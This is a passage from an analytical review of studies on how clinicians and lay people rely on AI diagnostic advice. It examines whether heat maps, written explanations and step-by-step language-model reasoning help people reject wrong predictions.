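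The preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast between trainees and fully trained clinicians. The 21 participants each read the records of four children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a decision. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and clinicians who had completed their training did so 67% of the time.

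Those percentages represent none of four decisions and four of six. An exact test on the ten decisions gives a p-value of about 0.08, so this difference alone is not firm evidence. The study's significant result (p = 0.031) comes from a test that also includes the cases where the suggestion was right. All ten decisions concerned two children, and one child's record accidentally included a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six participants who saw this suggestion got the case right, but only three of the six who read the record without the suggestion did, so people may have overlooked the sentence.

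Experience is also a poor guide to which clinicians will accept wrong advice. More than a quarter of the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study accepted both wrong diagnoses, including some whose overall accuracy was fairly high. Radiologists with more years of practice tended to be more accurate, but none of the characteristics measured, such as attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, significantly predicted who would be susceptible. A hospital could not use a questionnaire about these characteristics to identify who needs a warning.

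### Confidence

Goddard's review linked automation bias to low confidence in one's own judgement, and the pathology study partly supports this. Experts who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI (p = 0.050), but experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. These results are compatible because confidence while using the AI may come from the AI itself. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.30 without the AI and 3.64 with it.

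*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives some idea of how this happens. Trainee radiologists reread mammograms after seeing AI output and explained any changes they made. When they changed the rating, it was often because they noticed something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so the AI made them surer without leading them to look again.

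It is less clear whether low confidence is still a useful sign of error. In the autism study, participants were about as confident when the software was wrong (1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) as when it was right (1.31). Gaube's physicians were significantly more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. Gaube's finding deserves more weight because it rests on over 2,000 diagnoses, while only ten decisions in the autism study involved a wrong suggestion. It suggests that some physicians doubted the wrong advice they accepted, and that a well-timed prompt might have made them act on those doubts.

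### Experts who reject correct advice

Dratsch's results suggest that the very experienced radiologists judged the advice better, rather than simply rejecting more of it. They resisted far more wrong suggestions than the less experienced groups without rejecting more right ones. When a suggested rating is right, a radiologist can only be wrong by rejecting it, so the error rates on those cases are also the under-reliance rates, which were 20.3% for inexperienced, 18.7% for moderately experienced and 17.7% for very experienced readers. Gaube's radiologists also did better than the other physicians with both right and wrong advice.

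In the autism study, by contrast, the fully trained clinicians made the wrong decision in seven of 16 cases where the software was right, compared with five of 16 for the trainees. Leroy and colleagues see this as a sign that healthy scepticism can become excessive. They may be right, but a difference of two decisions is too small to show it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 50 physicians, provides better evidence that physicians leave good advice unused. Sánchez reports that physicians with access to GPT-4, another language model, had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Physicians may also have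 prompted the model poorly and never received the correct suggestions. The trial didn't test either explanation, so it doesn't give a rate of under-reliance.

Algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to use a system's advice. Medical Economics reports that it appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. That claim only partly fits the radiologists in Gaube's study, who rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI but followed it just as much.

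### Simulated advice and frequent errors

Researchers who write the wrong advice themselves can choose which cases get it and make it believable, but they can't ensure that it resembles a real model's mistakes. A simulation exaggerates the danger if a real model would make absurd errors that any physician would catch, and could understate it if the model would fail on the same subtle cases that physicians find hard. The pathology study avoids this problem by using a working model, but it measures bias too differently from the other studies to show which way simulated advice shifts the results.

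Experiments also include many wrong suggestions, because a study with one error in 100 cases would need a huge number of readings. The suggestions were wrong in 25% of cases in Gaube's experiment, 30% of the later cases in Dratsch's, and half of the flawed set in the language-model trial. If inexperienced radiologists were as accurate after correct suggestions and after wrong ones as in Dratsch's study, regardless of how often the system failed, they would rate 62% of mammograms correctly when 30% of suggestions were wrong and 77% when 5% were. The experiment therefore overstates the total harm a more accurate system would cause. But if automation bias grows with a system's accuracy, as Lyell and colleagues suggest, the experiment may understate how readily people would accept each rare mistake.

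Sánchez considers the error rate in Dratsch's study far higher than that of systems in clinical use. That may be true of mammography, but Sánchez's review includes a counterexample, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

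In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women in routine screening, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for reading by two radiologists without AI. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI rated the mammograms low-risk, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening, but these were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). Radiologists may still have made individual mistakes by following the AI, but in that programme any such mistakes did not outweigh the additional cancers it helped them find.

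## Why might an explanation raise or lower reliance on a wrong prediction?

To find out how an explanation affects reliance, researchers have to show people the same predictions with and without it. Most experiments of this kind recruit members of the public to judge things like product reviews, mazes and used cars, where mistakes harm nobody and hundreds of people can take part.

Researchers have offered three accounts of how explanations affect reliance, which could all be true at once. Explanations may expose faulty reasoning, which would lead people to reject wrong predictions. Their presence may make a model seem competent, which would lead people to accept more predictions, right or wrong. Or people may check a prediction only when checking takes little effort, in which case an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

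### Exposing faulty reasoning

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a medical case in which an explanation exposed a model's mistake. The model had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia, so medical experts who saw this in the explanation suspected that the model had picked up a misleading pattern in its data.

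That explanation described how the model worked in general. A clinician treating a patient usually sees only the factors behind that patient's prediction, and those can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong, as the hazy patch did on the X-ray of the man with heart failure.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of single predictions. Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people accept more predictions would have looked like an improvement. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some judged Amazon book reviews, and some answered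 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

Everyone helped by the model saw its answer and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the LSAT answer. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind its answer (p = .24). In no task did any explanation make people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone.

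On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the model make obvious mistakes and started ignoring it, because most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the model got wrong, and participants were told after each answer whether they had been correct. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

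These comparisons rest on very few wrong predictions, eight in each set of reviews and seven in the LSAT set, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. The LSAT result is also weak evidence on whether explanations expose faulty reasoning, because participants never saw the model's actual reasoning. The researchers could not find an automated way to produce good arguments, so one of them wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Participants who saw a wrong answer therefore saw a competent argument for it.

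Few participants used the explanations to look for mistakes. Only 17 comments, about 5% of those from people who had seen explanations, described checking the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to skim the review faster.

An explanation might also draw attention away from the case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached its estimate could make them less likely to notice large errors. The participants seem to have focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

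### The presence of an explanation

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people defer to language models partly because of how their answers look. Many models produce reasoning steps before the answer, and these steps resemble a person thinking a problem through. According to the paper, this resemblance makes the model seem able to reason, and people then defer if they also believe that it reasons better than they do. The paper reports no experiment of its own but cites research in which an apparent explanation raised trust even when its content was random.

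That research concerns trust, whereas the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, introduced in the first section, measured reliance. Its 240 participants, who all had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, each judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. All of them saw a language model's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and half also saw written explanations.

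| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Over-reliance rate | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Under-reliance rate | 30.1% | 25.4% |
| Correct decisions (calculated) | 62.4% | 65.4% |

With explanations, participants accepted significantly more correct advice (p = .007). They also rejected less wrong advice, but that drop was not statistically significant. The researchers could still report that explanations made reliance more appropriate, because they defined appropriate reliance as the share of decisions that were correct. Participants rejected so much good advice that they would have done better by accepting all advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct. Because the model was usually right, accepting more of its advice made them more accurate overall. If the model had been wrong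 more often than right, the same shift would have made them less accurate.

With explanations, acceptance rose more for right advice than for wrong advice, but the difference was not significant (p = .387), so the experiment did not show that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Another part of the experiment gives better evidence that a display can persuade people without informing them. The model also made one prediction for each car from the photographs alone and another from the written specifications alone, and half the participants saw these two predictions beside the overall one. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the overall prediction was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed with each other, which made their agreement uninformative.

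Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. The participants' mistake was understandable, since agreement can be a good sign in real systems and nobody had told them that it wasn't one here. But both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight car advertisements on which the verdicts agreed and eight on which they disagreed, so other cars might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

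### The cost of checking

A simple formula shows how the three accounts fit together. It is only an illustration, and none of these studies uses it. Let *c* be the cost of checking a prediction, *p* the accuracy that the user believes the model has, *d* the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong prediction. The user thinks the prediction is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. A check then has a chance *d* of finding the error and saving *L*, so checking pays when

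*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*.

Suppose a user believes a prediction has a 0.9 chance of being correct (*p*), a check has a 0.6 chance of catching an error (*d*), and relying on a wrong prediction causes a loss of 100 (*L*). The check is then worth up to 6. If the user checks by reading an explanation that reveals little, so that *d* is 0.1, the check is worth only 1. If the explanation instead raises the user's belief in the model's accuracy to 0.97 but leaves *d* at 0.6, a check is worth 1.8. A user who considers the effort of checking equivalent to a loss of 3 would check in the first case but not in the other two.

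An explanation can make errors easier to find and still discourage people from looking for them. If it raised *d* to 0.9 and *p* to 0.97, a check would be worth 2.7, less than half its original value. Checking less would be sensible if the model were right 97% of the time, but an explanation can raise people's opinion of a model without making it more accurate. An explanation can also lower *c*, which is how it helps on the third account.

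People don't do this arithmetic in their heads, and the formula ignores the risk that checking will lead them to reject a correct prediction. Still, if the effort and benefit of checking even roughly influence their choice, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 crowdworkers in total.

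Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake. The first study, with 340 people, compared three maze sizes.

| Maze | Reduction in over-reliance with the highlighted path | 95% credible interval |
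|---|---|---|
| Small (10 × 10) | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| Large (50 × 50) | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |

The numbers are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. The path clearly reduced over-reliance in the large mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium mazes too, but the results did not support this. The data can't rule out a benefit in the small mazes, because the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the path made no difference there.

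The second study made the explanation harder to use by replacing the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took longer to follow. People who got the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In the third study, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong suggestion.

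The written directions also show that, in this case, an explanation's presence was not enough to make people accept more of the AI's answers. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed things that might build trust, for example by calling the answers "suggestions" and reminding people that they could reject them. A product that presents its model as an expert might get a different result.

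In one of the remaining two studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent, as the formula predicts for a larger *L*. In the other, people were willing to give up more of their reward for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking may explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. People can easily judge a beer review without help, and checking an argument about an LSAT question may take as much effort as answering the question. This account is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and Bansal's experiment didn't vary how much effort checking took.

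The mazes also made errors unusually easy to recognise, because anyone can see when a path crosses a wall. When software lists age and blood pressure as the main reasons for a risk score, the list contains no such obvious sign of an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal, and that they don't know whether the results would hold for lower-quality explanations or higher-stakes decisions.

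The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, described in the first section, made checking easy in a more realistic task. Participants could open the documents behind the AI's verdict with one click, in the same window. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened the sources linked in a language model's answers only 22% to 28% of the time. In the fact-checking experiment, participants named the documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. In a pilot with no time limit, some were so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers redesigned the task to make people pay attention to the AI.

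Participants used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, though they turned to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate. Reading an explanation takes little effort, and people may check only the explanation even when the documents would reveal more errors. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict would then be especially harmful, because the reader would see no reason to open the documents.

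### Explanations that allow verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The paper compares this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long time to work out whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring takes only one look at each link. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find. One answer can also be easier to verify than its opposite, since a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

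Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which Fok and Weld think rarely helps. A list of influential factors doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Users may take the factors as confirmation if they match expectations, and explain away the difference if they don't. Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model used, largely irrelevant to individual decisions. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can leave the user unable to tell that it is wrong.

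They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the prediction, people and the model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the prediction and a confidence score.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. The table also records whether the user and model together outperformed each of them alone, which does not measure over-reliance. When a model is much more accurate than its users, as in many of these studies, they will struggle to outperform it whatever explanation they get, so some of the failures may come from the difference in accuracy.

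Fok and Weld include medical applications among the tasks where common explanations don't help people verify a prediction. Clinicians may be better able to do this than crowdworkers, though, because they can compare an explanation with what they know about the disease and the patient.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also put verification ahead of explanation, but by verification they mean having qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such tests would give users a more reliable estimate of how often a model is right, the *p* in the formula, but would not show a doctor whether the prediction for a particular patient is wrong.

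Meta-analyses give little reason to expect explanations to help much in general. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites one in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. Another, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Neither result rules out a benefit from explanations that are easy to check, because an average over many tasks could hide it.

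### Long series of tasks

Participants in these experiments often answer dozens of similar questions in a row. They may get bored and start accepting whatever the AI suggests, so the experiment itself could cause some of the over-reliance it measures. Zhang, Tong and colleagues note in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that studies reporting over-reliance commonly used 20 to 50 tasks, including the 50 reviews in Bansal's study.

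Researchers asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with the help of a model that was right 80% of the time. Each block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance through the series. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, and others did five at a time with at least an hour between sessions. About half of each group saw highlighted words as an explanation.

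Over-reliance generally rose during the series, by about 1.5 percentage points per block in the fitted model. People also sped up. In the single sitting without explanations, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10, which suggests that effort faded. Shorter sessions did not reduce over-reliance, but participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have been as tiresome as the long sitting. Zhang and colleagues also point out that people might come to trust an AI more as they use it, which would be a problem outside the laboratory too.

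Task length could affect over-reliance rates, but it is less likely to distort comparisons between people with and without explanations, because both groups usually do equally long series. It would distort the comparison only if fatigue changed how people responded to explanations. Among people who worked in short sessions, over-reliance rose over the series for those who saw explanations and fell slightly for those who didn't, which hints at such an effect. With 47 people divided among four conditions, this pattern could easily be noise. Averaged over the whole series, explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance (p = .484).

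## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong readings of medical images?

Unlike most of the crowdworkers in these experiments, clinicians can check an explanation against their medical knowledge. Researchers have studied whether this knowledge helps them catch wrong predictions about X-rays, scans and photographs of skin.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would help clinicians when a model was biased. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) had caused it. Each clinician saw two baseline cases without AI, then six with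 a model's predictions, of which three came from a standard model and three were systematically biased.

The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone, which makes 457 participants.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

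| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the heat maps, the biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by about two percentage points less. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps could have made the loss slightly worse or prevented more than half of it. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, which is a safer conclusion than the statement in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

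The trial doesn't give an over-reliance rate, because it compares a biased model with a standard one, which can also be wrong. But it shows that the heat maps fell far short of undoing the harm, even though they contained evidence of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age, not pneumonia, so a clinician who understood what the model was using would have had good reason to ignore the model.

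Clinicians may find it hard to tell from a heat map what the model relied on. On a chest X-ray the ribs and spine overlap the lungs, and a heat map has no labels, so a clinician looking for lung disease may well assume that the model's prediction was based on the lung. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, mixed in with three standard ones, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. The trial did not test whether either factor contributed to the result.

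### What a heat map leaves out

Some of the difficulty comes from the way software computes heat maps. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) applied a common method, Grad-CAM, to a chest X-ray model. The model divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid and measures the strength of 1,024 visual features in each cell. It learned these features from earlier images, and they have no names. Each may correspond to something a radiologist would recognise, such as haze, or to nothing familiar.

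Grad-CAM gives each feature a weight, *w*, which measures how much the model's score for the diagnosis would rise if the feature became slightly stronger, averaged over the grid. If *s* is the strength of a feature in one cell, then

heat of the cell = max(0, *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*s*₁₀₂₄).

The software then stretches the 49 values over the image and colours them.

The heat map sums 1,024 features into one number per cell, so it doesn't show which features mattered. Suppose haze has a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 4 in one cell, while bone texture has a weight of 2 and a strength of 1 in another. If no other features contribute, both cells have a heat of 2 and look identical. The formula also replaces negative totals with zero, which removes the regions that counted against the diagnosis. A physician deciding whether to reject a prediction would probably want to see those regions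 most. Each cell also covers about 2% of the image, which is too coarse to outline a small abnormality.

A heat map can correctly show where a model found its evidence in an image without showing what that evidence was. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make this point in a widely cited critique, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that clinicians are left to decide what in the highlighted region was important, and that people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked at. If so, a heat map over a plausible region will reassure a clinician whether or not the model used a sensible feature there.

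### Written explanations of chest X-rays

A written explanation can name the evidence for a prediction, while a heat map only shows where it is. Kayser and colleagues compared the two in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, with a software prediction for each. Twenty of the predictions came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

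Every prediction named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 70% of the time. They told participants that each condition used a different AI system, though the same model made all the predictions.

The model first predicted a finding and then generated text to accompany it, in a style learned from real radiology reports. When the finding was wrong, the model generated an argument for it that read like a radiologist's.

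Across all the X-rays, participants were about equally accurate in the four conditions. But when the prediction was wrong, they answered correctly less often with text alone than with a heat map alone (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both together (by 7.3 points). Both differences were statistically significant (p < .05). Since participants only had to accept or reject one finding, these are also differences in the over-reliance rate.

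Text explanations made participants more willing to agree with the model in general. They accepted 67.3% of predictions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds. Agreeing more often helped when the model was right, which may be why their overall accuracy was about the same.

On average, participants also ranked the system with text alone first and the one with heat maps last, below the system that gave no explanation. They thought the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although the two were equally accurate. This fits the account that an explanation makes a model seem competent. Haste is a less likely cause, since participants spent an average of 42.8 seconds on a case with text and 36.0 seconds on one with no explanation, though some of the extra time must have gone on reading.

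### Correct explanations of wrong predictions

Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate, from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was factually correct. This rating is separate from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe the image correctly without reflecting what the model used. A correct explanation can also accompany a wrong prediction. In the hypothetical case of the man with heart failure, the heat map marked a real patch of haze, but the diagnosis of pneumonia was wrong.

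The researchers gave names to the four combinations:

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Participants did better in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the prediction. In those cases, a heat map and text together made them 6.3 percentage points more accurate than no explanation (p < .005) and 4.5 points more accurate than a heat map alone (p < .05). When the quality of the explanation and prediction did not match, participants were 4.9 points less accurate with heat maps (p < .05). In one "misleading" case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants tended to agree with the model.

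Text on its own followed this pattern less closely, because participants often accepted predictions that came with poor text. This helped when the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, and participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map. But when the prediction was wrong and the text was comparatively accurate, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation.

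The last result implies that a company that improved its explanations without improving its predictions could leave clinicians with fewer clues to the remaining errors. Explanations with fewer factual mistakes are better when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the mistakes in the explanation are what alert the clinician.

It is unclear how often this would happen in a hospital. Kayser and colleagues picked cases so that good and bad explanations were both well represented. They note that explanations of wrong predictions usually contain much less correct information, so in ordinary use the quality of an explanation may match the correctness of the prediction more often than it did in the experiment. The paper also makes many comparisons, several reported only as p < .05, so the individual differences deserve less weight than the general pattern.

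### Step-by-step reasoning

The text in that experiment was short, and the readers were not specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave longer explanations to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list.

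One group worked alone. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation; a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification; or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
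|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the lower one is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and the higher one is for wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. With step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis had an incorrect explanation.

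Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (P = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for that. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about as often with step-by-step reasoning (about 30% of the time) as without it (25% to 31%).

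Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but they point out that this analysis excludes the cases in which the format made the most difference. A statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still showed a benefit from the reasoning (P = 0.016). The reasoning may well have helped beyond the extra correct diagnosis, then, but probably by persuading radiologists to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

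The result for the ranked lists is more surprising, because physicians learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Radiologists who saw five possibilities still ended up with the model's wrong first choice in most cases. Output length can't explain this, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189. Readers may assume that the first entry in a list was chosen after a fair comparison with the others.

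Another possible explanation is that the groups saw different sets of mistakes. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, whereas the step-by-step answer was wrong in four. Some of the extra mistakes in the list format may have been tempting enough that radiologists would have made them without the model.

Text increased over-reliance in Kayser's experiment, while step-by-step reasoning did not clearly do so here. Two differences might explain this. The radiologists knew more about the task than Kayser's participants, and they had an error to find in the reasoning whenever the diagnosis was wrong, whereas some of the wrong predictions in Kayser's experiment came with largely correct text. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much each of these mattered.

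### Lay people and physicians looking at skin

In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu and colleagues examined expertise more directly by testing both members of the public and primary care physicians, who see many skin complaints but are not dermatologists. The AI gave a prediction with a confidence score, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation written by a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, 2026).

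Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on lay people who had to decide whether a mole was cancerous. When the AI was right, written explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The written explanations also tended to make them more confident in their wrong answers.

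If those changes are percentage points and stay the same however often the AI is right, text-backed advice would help lay people overall only when the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. The AI in the study was accurate enough to help them. But the same explanations would do harm if a company attached them to a model below that threshold, and people at home have no way of knowing whether the model they are using is accurate enough.

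Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. But vague explanations make wrong readings harder to catch, because a phrase like "irregular appearance" fits almost any mole and a reader can rarely find anything in it that contradicts the image.

The physicians were better at rejecting wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation. Zewe reports that they performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it would be premature to tell hospitals to remove the explanations. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

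Lead author Orson Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the study's finding that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own judgement. The people who deferred most were also those who did worst without AI, and they would have had the least to check an explanation against.

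But the groups differed in task as well as expertise. Lay people answered a yes-or-no question about cancer, while physicians listed possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Physicians could therefore add the AI's wrong suggestion to their list without giving up the right answer, which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow. This difference may explain some of the physicians' resistance. Giving both groups the same task would show how much.

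### What experts and non-experts gain

Correct explanations seem to help people who know less about the task, at least when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues followed up their earlier chest X-ray experiment with one in which all the advice was correct. The 222 physicians each reviewed eight X-rays, some with marks showing where the suggested condition was visible and others with the advice alone.

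The marks made physicians in internal and emergency medicine 5.66 percentage points more accurate (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.41 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). The gains are too close for the experiment to show a real difference between the groups. On one difficult X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists a lot too.

Because all the advice was correct, the experiment measured only under-reliance and can't show whether a mark in the wrong place would have led physicians to a wrong diagnosis just as effectively. The marks were also more reliable than most heat maps, because experts had verified the advice. A physician who follows a correct mark sees the abnormality for herself, whereas a Grad-CAM heat map may highlight a broad area that may or may not include it.

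Specialists have less to gain from being shown where to look, and they are better able to notice when nothing is there. This would largely explain why text misled lay people and non-specialist doctors more clearly than it did radiologists in these experiments. However, Jabbour's participants regularly treated patients with respiratory failure, and the heat maps still did not clearly protect them from the model's errors. Knowing about the disease may not be enough if the explanation does not show what the model used.

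### Explanations that name what to look for

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a model that diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model's explanation names the features it detected and outlines each one on the image, so that the reader can check them. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 close-up skin images with the features that support a diagnosis. The researchers trained the model to detect melanoma features and to diagnose melanoma when it found at least two.

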